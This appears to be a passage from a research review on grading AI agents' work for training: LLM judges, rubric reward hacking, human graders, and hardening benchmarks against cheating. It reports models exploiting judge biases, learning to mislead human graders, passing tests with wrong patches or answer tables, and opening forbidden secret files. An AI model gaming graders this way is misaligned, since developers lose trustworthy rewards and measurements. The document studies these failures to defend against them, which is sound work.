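| Qwen3-1.7B itself, prompted | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4 |

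Judges that reason before giving a score did much better than conventional reward models. The benefit of training the judge is less certain. The trained judge beat the prompted one by 1.5 points, but excluding one competition shrinks that lead to 0.3 points. Judges trained on solutions from other models scored 41.1 and 40.4, slightly below the prompted one.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that developers often prefer trained judges because they perform better at smaller sizes and resist common biases. On the disputed mathematical answers, however, the general-purpose Qwen3-4B agreed with the annotators in 92.3% of cases, slightly more often than a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to compare answers (91.7%).

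Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.6 points when trained on its own verdicts, with no answer key and no stronger model. The problems have final answers, but without a key the model had to judge each solution by its reasoning, as a person would grade a proof. Training it to judge its own solutions brought no further gain, and the score was 37.8.

The larger gains came from a judge with almost 19 times as many parameters as the model in training, so its scores could transfer some of the larger model's knowledge. A laboratory training its strongest model has no stronger model to use as a judge.

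### Judges that check the work for themselves

The judges described so far read a fixed text. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts them with judges that reach a verdict by carrying out explicit checks. To grade a budget, such a judge might open the spreadsheet and recalculate the totals. Reading alone is often unreliable. When Rajan asked a model whether new tests would block wrong patches, 38% of the verdicts that could be checked by running the code were wrong. However, every extra check takes time and more calls to the model, and a program can do the routine ones with less computation.

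### Office work graded by programs and a model

WorkForge, a system that researchers at Tencent and Fudan University published in October 2026, divides grading between programs and a model. It produced 16,665 office tasks in 40 professional fields (*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents*, 2026).

Experts first describe how they work. A teacher, for example, might compare pupils' test answers with the answer key, group the mistakes, and use the teaching materials to write explanations. An agent then searches the web for real files that fit the description and downloads them. The average task has 42 files. Next, the pipeline records facts about each file, such as its purpose, structure and contents.

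A model uses these facts to write the instruction and a hidden solution plan. The pipeline checks the plan's main claims against the files, then writes about 22 grading criteria per task. Tying the criteria to facts in the files makes a rubric less likely to require something the files can't support.

Programs check exact requirements, and the first score is the share of checks passed. In the teacher's task, a program could check the number of pupils who got question 4 wrong. A language model scores each of the other criteria from 0 to 10, using a guide for each one. One criterion might be whether an explanation addresses the pupils' actual mistake. The second score is the average of the model's scores, divided by 10. The agent doing the task sees only the files and the instruction.

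To compare the graders, the researchers selected three sets of 1,000 attempts from the same pool of tasks. Every attempt had a score of at least 0.7, using the model's score for one set, the programs' score for another and the mean of the two for the third. The researchers trained a model on each set and tested it on two benchmarks of professional work.

| How attempts were selected | Agents' Last Exam, score | Agents' Last Exam, tasks passed | APEX-Agents, score |
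|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 15.6 | 4.8% | 11.2 |
| Programs' score | 14.9 | 4.8% | 10.9 |
| Mean of both | 22.1 | 11.4% | 15.4 |

The mean is a stricter filter. Any attempt with a mean of at least 0.7 must reach 0.7 on at least one of the two scores, so it would also have qualified for one of the other sets. The mean removes attempts that do well on one score but badly on the other, such as a report with the right figures and a useless explanation. An attempt with a perfect score from the programs still needs at least 0.4 from the model.

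The size of the advantage is uncertain because scores can differ by about two points between training sets of the same size. In a separate experiment on the amount of data, training on 1,000 attempts gave a score of 15.7 on Agents' Last Exam, and training on 1,000 long attempts gave 17.5.

WorkForge trains models by imitation of the selected attempts, not by reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore shows that the two graders together choose better examples, but it does not test how reliable they would remain as a reward.

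Training on the full collection raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base's score on Agents' Last Exam from 11.4 to 28.7. That model had only been through pretraining, so almost any good examples of office work might have helped. Qwen3.5-27B, which had already received further training, improved only from 32.7 to 33.9. The researchers acknowledge that experts did little to calibrate the graders, which look mainly at the finished files and ignore how the agent produced them.

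### Rubric scores that rise without better answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

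Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three checking models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

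The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often, illustrated here with the warfarin rubric. A judge may credit a criterion that the answer only half meets, such as by suggesting paracetamol without the dose limit, which would add 0.7 / 3.9, or 0.18, to the reward. It may credit something the answer only implies, such as the advice to ask a pharmacist. Or it may accept a vague remark about side effects as a warning about bleeding. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in similar proportions.

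A stronger judge therefore helps only partly, because it can't correct flaws in the rubric. When the three checking models compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

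The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including particular content, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault, so longer answers could score higher. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by training with rebalanced rubrics.

A rubric can be changed during training to cover faults that emerge as the model learns. Mahmoud and colleagues cite methods that do this by comparing pairs of answers to derive new criteria. They suggest trying these methods, or adding criteria for specific faults, but they kept their own rubrics fixed.

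Another option is to stop training in time. They propose a signal for when to stop that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the trainer measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. A small difference means that the model already answers much as it would with the rubric in its prompt. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the checking models' score, while the weak judge's score kept rising to the end.

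*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also compares the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's every 20 steps and checks whether the gap grows. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount produces a constant gap, so a growing gap shows that the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular.

But the stronger judge can be fooled too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors, describes an experiment in which training against reasoning judges produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge used as a check. These answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. The review also covers experiments in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. An auditing agent that did not see the judge flagged all six runs in which a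 model exploited a bias.

### Judging a model as strong as the judge

Judging gets harder as models improve. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect in mathematics, factual knowledge and language reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues saw a similar pattern when training judges. Solutions from an older Llama model were the easiest to assess, followed by those from Qwen3-1.7B and then Qwen3-8B. Zhang also had leading models judge wrong programs that had passed their tests. Even the best judge did far worse on the leading models' mistakes than on a weaker model's, although the experiment covered only two leading models and one benchmark.

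The remedy is to give the judge information or tools that the graded model did not have. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, a reference answer raised the accuracy of the prompted Qwen3-32B by 16 percentage points, and training then raised it to 92%. WorkForge likewise gives its judge recorded facts and a hidden solution plan.

Developers also worry that a model will be lenient toward its own work, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang reports that Khullar and colleagues found models monitoring an agent to be more lenient when the conversation's format implied that the actions were their own. Guey and Bougault found no such preference when models judged revisions of their own drafts. In Zhang's experiment, telling a model that it had written some code did not make it more protective of that code.

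A judge that is equally lenient toward every rollout would matter little in GRPO. All the rollouts in a group come from the same model, and adding the same amount to every score raises the group's mean by that amount, so the advantages don't change. Leniency does harm when it depends on style, because training then reinforces that style, or when a pass-or-fail judge is so lenient that it accepts every rollout, which leaves no training signal. Using a judge from a different model family, or a panel of several judges, reduces the risk.

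Judges make systematic errors, so an evaluator needs trustworthy labels for some answers, usually from people, to correct a judge's estimate of a model's accuracy. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

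Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a judge grades 80% of its answers correctly. The judge is most useful if it rejects every wrong answer and its only mistakes are rejecting correct ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.375, so unlimited verdicts from the judge reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed for a given precision by 37.5%, from 1,000 to 625. As both accuracies rise together toward 100%, the saving approaches one half. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice.

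*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes including the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate. This makes better use of what the evaluator knows about the judge, but someone has to establish those rates first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that a correction that works for one model may not work for another.

The theorem does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the model, as it may be if it has a reference answer or access to the files. The theorem also concerns measurement, not training. GRPO needs only scores that tend to rank better rollouts above worse ones, which is how Qwen3-1.7B could improve with itself as judge. But measuring how much such training has improved a model, using a judge no more accurate than that model, still takes at least half as many trustworthy labels as measuring it without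 a judge.

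## What human graders do

People can judge work that no program can check, and they can notice when a task itself is broken. But they are far too slow to grade every attempt in training. A modest run of 1,000 steps, with 64 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, produces 512,000 attempts. At five minutes each, grading them would take about 42,700 hours, or 21 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Hiring more people would only partly solve this, because each step's attempts must be scored before the algorithm can update the model. A hundred graders would take about 26 minutes to grade the 512 attempts in one step, and the training chips would sit idle during that time.

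Five minutes is also a low estimate for professional work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, experts took over an hour on average to compare finished pieces of work.

### Work that people do once per task

Developers therefore spend people's time on work that a training run can reuse. An expert writes a task and its rubric once, and a program or a model then grades thousands of attempts at it. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that depend on blueprints, charts, scans and other images. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, collecting the files, producing a reference answer and writing a rubric with an average of 71 criteria. A second expert with the same kind of job reviewed the result. At that pace, preparing 10,000 training tasks would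 take 30,000 to 80,000 hours. The hours needed to grade the whole run above fall within that range, but developers could reuse the tasks for the next model.

Another person can attempt the task without seeing the answer. If they succeed, the task is possible and its instruction contains enough information. This check is most useful when the model never solves the task.

People also review samples of rewarded attempts, as the maintainers in METR's study did with AI patches that had passed the tests. Checking 400 rewarded attempts at five minutes each takes 33 hours. If 10% of all rewarded attempts are wrong, a sample this size will usually give an estimate between 7% and 13%.

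Human graders also label a sample of work so that developers can compare a model grader's verdicts with the human labels and adjust the model grader's prompt or rubric. How well this calibration can work depends on how much the human graders agree with one another.

### How far experts agree

In GDPval, experts saw a request and its reference files, and ranked unlabelled pieces of work by professionals and models. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their verdicts, so graders who tossed coins would average 50%. Average agreement was 71% between experts and 66% between experts and a grader based on GPT-5.

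Singh, Yogin and colleagues had three experts mark one piece of work for each of 50 tasks, criterion by criterion, without knowing which model had produced it. The experts agreed 99.8% of the time. A model grader, GPT-6 Luna, which could open the files and run code, agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time.

The gap between 71% and 99.8% comes largely from what graders were asked to judge. GDPval's experts weighed accuracy against style, format and relevance, while graders using the MKA rubrics checked whether a particular value or label was present. The MKA study also left out the criteria with the lowest weights. Scores can vary widely when graders don't share a rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people working from different rubrics gave the same business case scores from 0% to 100%.

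GPT-6 Luna was more often too lenient than too strict. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had marked as failed, for example when a report mentioned the right value but gave a different one as its answer. It failed 2.1% of those that most experts had marked as passed, often because it required exact wording. Overall, it was wrong on 3.8% of criteria, or nearly three in a rubric of 71.

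Medicine falls between the two. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. However, the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in only 35% of cases.

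Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, so replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Task writers can supply missing context, but it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

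Two further comparisons come from *MeditronFO* (2026) and *SoK* (2026). *MeditronFO* tested the model Gemma-4-31B on the same physicians' labels. *SoK* reviews legal grading and includes a study of US legal research. The table uses each study's own measure, so figures are comparable only within a row. Macro F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the "met" and "not met" labels. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

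| Study | What graders decide | Measure | Experts with each other | Model with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which work is better | Agreement | 71% | 66% |
| Singh, Yogin and colleagues | Whether a criterion is met | Agreement | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *MeditronFO* | Whether a criterion is met | Macro F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| *SoK*, US legal research | Whether a criterion is met | Kappa | 0.64 | 0.71 to 0.73 |

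### What agreement can't establish

In the last two rows, the model seems to do better than the experts. The legal comparison is uneven, though, because the model is compared with the majority verdict of three attorneys, while the attorneys are compared with each other. Suppose three experts and a model are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of the experts will agree on 68% of items. The majority of the three will be right on 90%, so the model will agree with the majority on 74% and appear better than the experts, although it is equally accurate.

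He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct for this by also comparing each person with the combined rating of the others. They applied the method to human ratings of code summaries, commit messages (short descriptions of code changes) and code readability. The best model judge from each original study scored below the human baseline overall. On the code summaries that raters disputed most, GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge content better than people did, but so did a person put in the judge's place. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

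The HealthBench comparison is fairer because the model and the physicians are both scored against individual physicians' labels, but it can't show that the model is right more often. In the example above, a perfect grader would agree with any one expert on only 80% of items. A model that had learned the experts' shared mistakes could agree with them more often. Once a model grader agrees with experts about as much as they agree with each other, developers need other evidence to improve it, such as a reference answer or a check that runs the work.

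A grader can also agree closely with a human panel on average while reflecting only the majority's view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models scored the same 15 exam answers. All 29 scored ten of the answers alike. On the other five, one examiner's reading differed from the other two's, and no model reproduced that examiner's reading. Choosing the judge that agrees best with the panel therefore tends to select the majority's reading, even where the minority's may be defensible.

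A rubric that produces agreement does not necessarily measure quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks, then asked practising lawyers to judge them. The order produced by the lawyers' pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, against 0.15 when they scored the documents with expert-written rubrics. Rubric scoring also took more than twice as long. The gap was much smaller for single judgements, which matched the intended order 67% of the time with pairwise comparison and 54% with rubrics. The intended levels came from different prompts, so they are only a stand-in for real quality, but the lawyers evidently saw differences that the rubric scores did not reflect.

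### Repairing broken tasks

Human review has had its clearest measurable effect in repairing benchmarks, whose tasks have the same parts as training tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks and discarded 89. Language models first searched for faulty tasks. One compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution, and another read failed attempts to decide whether the task or the model attempting it was at fault. They flagged 200 tasks in the last round of audits, and 23 engineers ruled on every flag, citing the file and line that supported each decision.

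The engineers spent 404 hours ruling on the 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each. The average over all 480 tasks is about 50 minutes, which understates the time each ruling took. Of the repairs, 223 changed only grading files, such as scripts that ran too many tests.

One task asked for a scan of installed Mac applications. When an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test expected "Sample", but the instruction led models to report "Sample.app". The engineers added the missing rule to the instruction. They never changed a test to fit an instruction, and they discarded tasks whose tests were wrong. For each corrected task, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution wrote a solution using only the corrected instruction. The engineers kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

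The engineers left 43 of the 200 flagged tasks unchanged, so editing every flagged task automatically would have altered many sound ones. On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, and at least one of the tested systems solved every task, which shows that correct work can now pass. But Rajan later used a language model to attack 100 of the repaired tasks and found 23 that accepted a wrong solution. One of these solutions was just a table of answers to the 16 tested queries. A blind solve can't reveal this fault, because it tests only whether good work passes.

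Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, went through human review and attempts to exploit it before release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found that 28 tasks needed repair. In 16 of them, the instruction and the tests didn't match, which careful review could have caught. In the other 12, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website, so even a perfect review at release would not have prevented the fault.

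In their system, agents gather evidence from task files, past attempts and user reports, run the reference solution and draft a repair. The agents can't change the benchmark themselves, and a maintainer decides on any changes. Measured against the final repairs, the agents found 20 of the 28 faulty tasks (71.4%), and 20 of their 35 flags were correct (57.1%). The repairs moved some models' scores by up to 12 percentage points, mainly because the tests began to accept valid solutions, but the overall ranking barely changed.

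### How people get it wrong

A grader with five minutes can't rerun an analysis or read every file, so a confident and tidy answer has an advantage. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human feedback in the usual way, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether answers were correct. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers from the trained models more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. Graders with more time might have caught more errors.

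Later work suggests that grading gets harder as models improve. In GDPval, experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Training against model judges has also made grading harder, by producing answers that fool even the stronger judges used as a check.

A person without the relevant expertise may be a worse grader than a model. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares ratings of summaries by crowd workers and two models with ratings by experts. On coherence, consistency and relevance, both models agreed with the experts far more than the crowd did. For consistency, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.35, compared with 0.65 for the model Gemma 3, on a scale where 0 is chance. On fluency, neither the models nor the crowd matched the experts.

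Contractors may also hand the job to a language model. Barber and Denain interviewed a researcher who worried about this, and a startup founder who said that finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling quality. None of the interviewees gave a figure for how often contractors do this. The practice would especially undermine calibration, because comparing a model grader with the "human" labels would then measure how well one model agrees with another. Comparing contractors' labels wouldn't expose the problem either, since two people using the same model would agree almost perfectly.

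GDPval's organisers did much of their quality control before the work began. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten contributed tasks. Each task then went through five human reviews on average. During the work, a project can require graders to give reasons that someone else can check, like the file and line citations in the SWE-Bench Pro repair. It can also slip in work with known faults that current models overlook, which would catch careless graders and those who had passed the job to a model.

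## Testing a grader before training

Work with known faults can expose a bad program or model grader as well as a careless human one. Builders can run these tests before training starts, with the cheapest checks first:

1. Grade the reference solution, which must pass.
2. Grade an empty attempt, which must fail.
3. Grade attempts that are wrong in known ways, which must also fail.
4. Have a language model search for other wrong attempts that the grader accepts.
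5. Run every accepted attempt alongside the reference solution to find out whether it really is wrong.
6. Repair the grader and repeat all the checks, because a repair can introduce new errors.

### Why small error rates matter on hard tasks

How accurate a grader has to be depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, and grades 1,000 attempts.

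| Correct attempts | Correct attempts rewarded | Wrong attempts rewarded | Share of rewards that go to wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 80 | 30% |
| 20 | 19 | 98 | 84% |

The grader is equally accurate in both rows, but the harder tasks have 49 wrong attempts for every correct one. To keep wrong attempts to a tenth of those rewarded, the grader could accept 2.6% of wrong attempts on the easier tasks but only 0.2% on the harder ones.

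A grader's precision is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. As *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, precision depends on how common correct attempts are, so a figure measured on one model's attempts may not hold for another's.

A grader's error rates can also change with the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the model being graded. *Checking the Checkers* describes a grader without reference answers that rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. If the grader in the example accepted only 51% of correct attempts on the harder tasks, wrong work would get 91% of the rewards. The share of wrong answers caught by the grader in the paper also fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model got stronger. An audit that uses easy problems or a weak model's attempts can therefore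 make a grader look better than it will be in training.

### Attempts whose score is known in advance

Testing a grader on the reference solution and on an empty attempt takes one run each, and Prime Intellect used both tests to filter its collections. Skipping the empty attempt can leave a serious flaw in the grader undetected. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites a finding that agents that do nothing pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because the grader accepts an empty response.

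Rana and Ivanov's own 300 tasks, set in a business-management program, passed both checks. Each task's instruction, starting database, reference solution and grader come from a single mathematical description, so they rarely contradict each other. But if that description contained a wrong invoicing rule, all four would share the mistake and the task would still pass both checks. Another of their checks, which compares attempts with the best possible result calculated by a solver, might reveal the mistake. An attempt that appears to follow every rule and still beats that result points to an error in the description or the grader.

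Known wrong attempts, such as a patch that edits the test or the leap-day patch that handles only 2024, test more of the grader. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) requires the grader to reject such attempts before a task is released. Across three tasks, four honest solutions must score 1 and 40 scripted cheats must score 0. If someone later finds another way to cheat, it is added to the list and the task gets a new version.

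Some of the cheats complete the task but break a rule. One task is to replace a leaked credential without opening other services' secret files. Three Claude models opened such a file in 11 of 24 attempts. Opening a file leaves no trace in the final state, so Ghosh's grader reads a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter.

Builders can also make wrong attempts by editing correct ones, as Abrich did with AppWorld and WorkArena. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents an agent benchmark, alters reference actions in ways known either to break the solution or to leave it correct. A grader that rejects the harmless edits is too strict.

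Rajan applied this method to the graders of 40 scientific tasks, using 780 altered copies of the reference outputs with changes such as added noise or missing values. Five of the graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. A language-model agent had earlier been given an hour per task to attack the graders. It finished four of these five tasks and failed to fool the grader in any of them. Altered outputs reveal loose tolerances and values that the grader never checks, which attackers can miss because they look for shortcuts.

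### Fuzzing a grader with generated answers

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs to find those it handles wrongly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzes graders by generating right and wrong answers from templates and running each through a permissive grader and a strict one. An answer that only the permissive grader accepts may expose a flaw. Typical flaws are taking a number from anywhere in the response, ignoring unexpected fields in a tool call, and running only the tests the model can see.

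Ray's deliberately faulty graders accepted 83% of wrong mathematical answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. These rates depend on the planted bugs and the chosen templates, so they don't estimate how often graders fail in practice. Ray also didn't train a language model against the graders.

A test of existing software is more informative. Math-verify, a program that checks mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had labelled wrong. All ten contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether they were wrong depends on the format the task requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60. Ray warns that a stricter checker can have a lower false-positive rate simply because it accepts fewer formats, but in this test both programs accepted all 40 correct answers.

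A checker for tool calls rejected all 80 wrong calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A high rejection rate on wrong answers is weak evidence that a grader works unless the grader also accepts correct answers in the same format.

### Searching for wrong patches that pass

The November 2026 version of Rajan's audit uses a model to search for patches that pass a task's tests without solving the issue, then checks everything the search finds. It covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two Python projects. For each task, the model gets the issue, the tests that a repair must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which it must not copy. It then proposes up to three patches.

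Rajan runs the patches in the task's container and compares the passing patches with the reference. If the text is the same, the patch is the right fix. Otherwise, another model writes a program that calls the changed code in both versions on 6 to 12 inputs. For the leap-day bug, the program might try 29 February 2028, which would expose a patch that handles only 2024.

| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch that behaves differently | Tasks where it differs on a case stated in the issue |
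|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference excerpt, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The audit counts a task as accepting a wrong patch if it accepts a patch that behaves differently from the reference on any input. The last column is a stricter measure, since a patch that differs only where the issue leaves the behaviour open may be a valid alternative.

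Comparing the patches with the reference fix changed the audit's first result. Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them it passed only with the correct fix. The 28.6% in the audit's first version included those three. Without the excerpt, 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing patches matched the reference. The shortest passing patch is often the correct fix, and the model may have memorized some of these fixes in pretraining.

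The sample is small, and it isn't random because Rajan took the tasks in dataset order. Even with a random sample of 49, a result of 22.4% would be compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 36%. A person read only Sonnet 4's passing patches.

Public results from 134 systems give limited evidence that the weak tests matter. The systems' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could cheat on than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap arises because a model can pass all of the tasks in the first group but only some of those in the second. When Rajan compared the first group only with other passable tasks, a single attacking run showed no clear effect, and three runs combined showed a modest one.

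Rajan also examined the training attempts published with SWE-smith, all of which had passed their tests. The check covered 873 attempts, each from a different task, whose patch was worded differently from the reference patch. In 169 of them (19.4%), the patch gave a different result than the reference on a case described in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873). It judged 91 harmless, for example because only the order of the output differed, and 18 unclear.

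A second model agreed with 56 of the 60 cases marked as wrong and marked 32 more, so the estimate ranges from 6.4%, counting only cases both models marked, to 10.5%, counting cases either marked. The same method gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym's training attempts and 2.3% for a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. No person labelled these cases, and the SWE-smith attempts come from 12 repositories that were not chosen at random.

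These rates are much lower than the attack rates because the models were trying to do the tasks. A model in training also starts by attempting the task, so its attempts are a useful guide to which tasks will give false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from a model that had received no reinforcement learning on these tasks, and counted how many passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. On short Python problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards each task later gave in training.

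The larger set of tests was also imperfect. A review confirmed that about 48% of the rewards these tests had marked as false had gone to wrong code.

### Repairing the grader

When an attack succeeds, a language model can write a test meant to reject the wrong patch and accept the reference patch. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of these tests failed on the reference patch, for example because they imported code from the wrong place or checked for the opposite of the function's documented behaviour.

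Running a repair is a more reliable check than asking another model whether it works. In the version of the repair process that didn't run new tests on the reference, the judging model marked seven of eight vulnerable tasks as fixed, but execution confirmed only one. Rajan later had models write tests for 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's training attempts, ran the tests, and obtained working ones for 290 of the fixes.

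A grader checked only against the reference solution can still be too strict. To address this, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses three roles. One model tries to pass without doing the task, a second edits the grader to reject the attack, and a third attempts the task honestly. If the honest attempt fails, the edit is undone. The process repeats until three attacks in a row fail or the budget runs out.

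They had first measured how many tasks needed such repairs. Three leading models tried to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the graders and succeeded on 323 (16%). A model judge separated cheating from honest solutions, and a manual check of 49 environments found no mistakes in its verdicts. Models often found several ways to cheat on the same task, so blocking one could leave the others open.

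Zeng, Zhong and colleagues reported 409 vulnerable tasks out of 1,860 (22%) in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026). Both papers count 3,632 successful attacks, so the higher figure is probably due to a different way of counting tasks that appear in more than one collection.

The first version of the loop cut a stronger attacker's success rate on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks from 39% to 17%, but it also cut the share of honest attempts that passed from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics chips, Zhong and colleagues saved computation by checking repairs with the reference solution instead of a fresh honest attempt. The final grader blocked every test attack, but it also blocked every honest solution. A repair had blocked the standard function that other solutions use to load their code, and the reference solution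 still passed because it didn't use that function. After a model relaxed two of the restrictions, the grader accepted over 90% of honest attempts and still blocked all the attacks.

The October version moves the grader to a separate container and copies over only the files the grader needs. This version accepts a repair only if a model reviewer finds that the task's requirements haven't changed, known good solutions still pass, and a new honest attempt succeeds. The attacker can read the grader, which helps a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might discover without seeing the grader.

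Zeng, Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested the graders with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.

| Rounds of attack and repair | Honest attempts accepted | Attacks accepted when the attacker can't read the grader | Attacks accepted when it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| 0 (separate container only) | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
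| 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader reduced the success of an attacker that couldn't read it more than all the later repairs did. The last ten rounds lowered that attacker's success by only one point, although they still helped against an attacker that could read the grader. The repairs had to be checked, because without checks the grader ended up accepting only 71.2% of honest attempts.

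Some tasks can't be repaired this way. Zhong and colleagues mention one that requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so checking the final state can't show whether the file was overwritten first.

### Writing new tests for each accepted attempt

A fixed set of tests covers only mistakes that someone anticipated. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes new tests for each attempt that has already passed. A model lists the instruction's requirements, looks for any that the attempt may have missed, and writes tests for them. *TestJack* keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. Another model then decides whether the instruction requires the tested behaviour.

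TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) from five coding benchmarks. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written from scratch to avoid the usual weaknesses. DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the rejections, so the overall rate is a poor estimate of the rate on a typical benchmark.

A cheaper version audits a few attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks, it caught 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected, at 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit agreed with only 49.2% of its rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to instructions that leave some behaviour unspecified. A training grader that used these shared tests could therefore reject many valid solutions.

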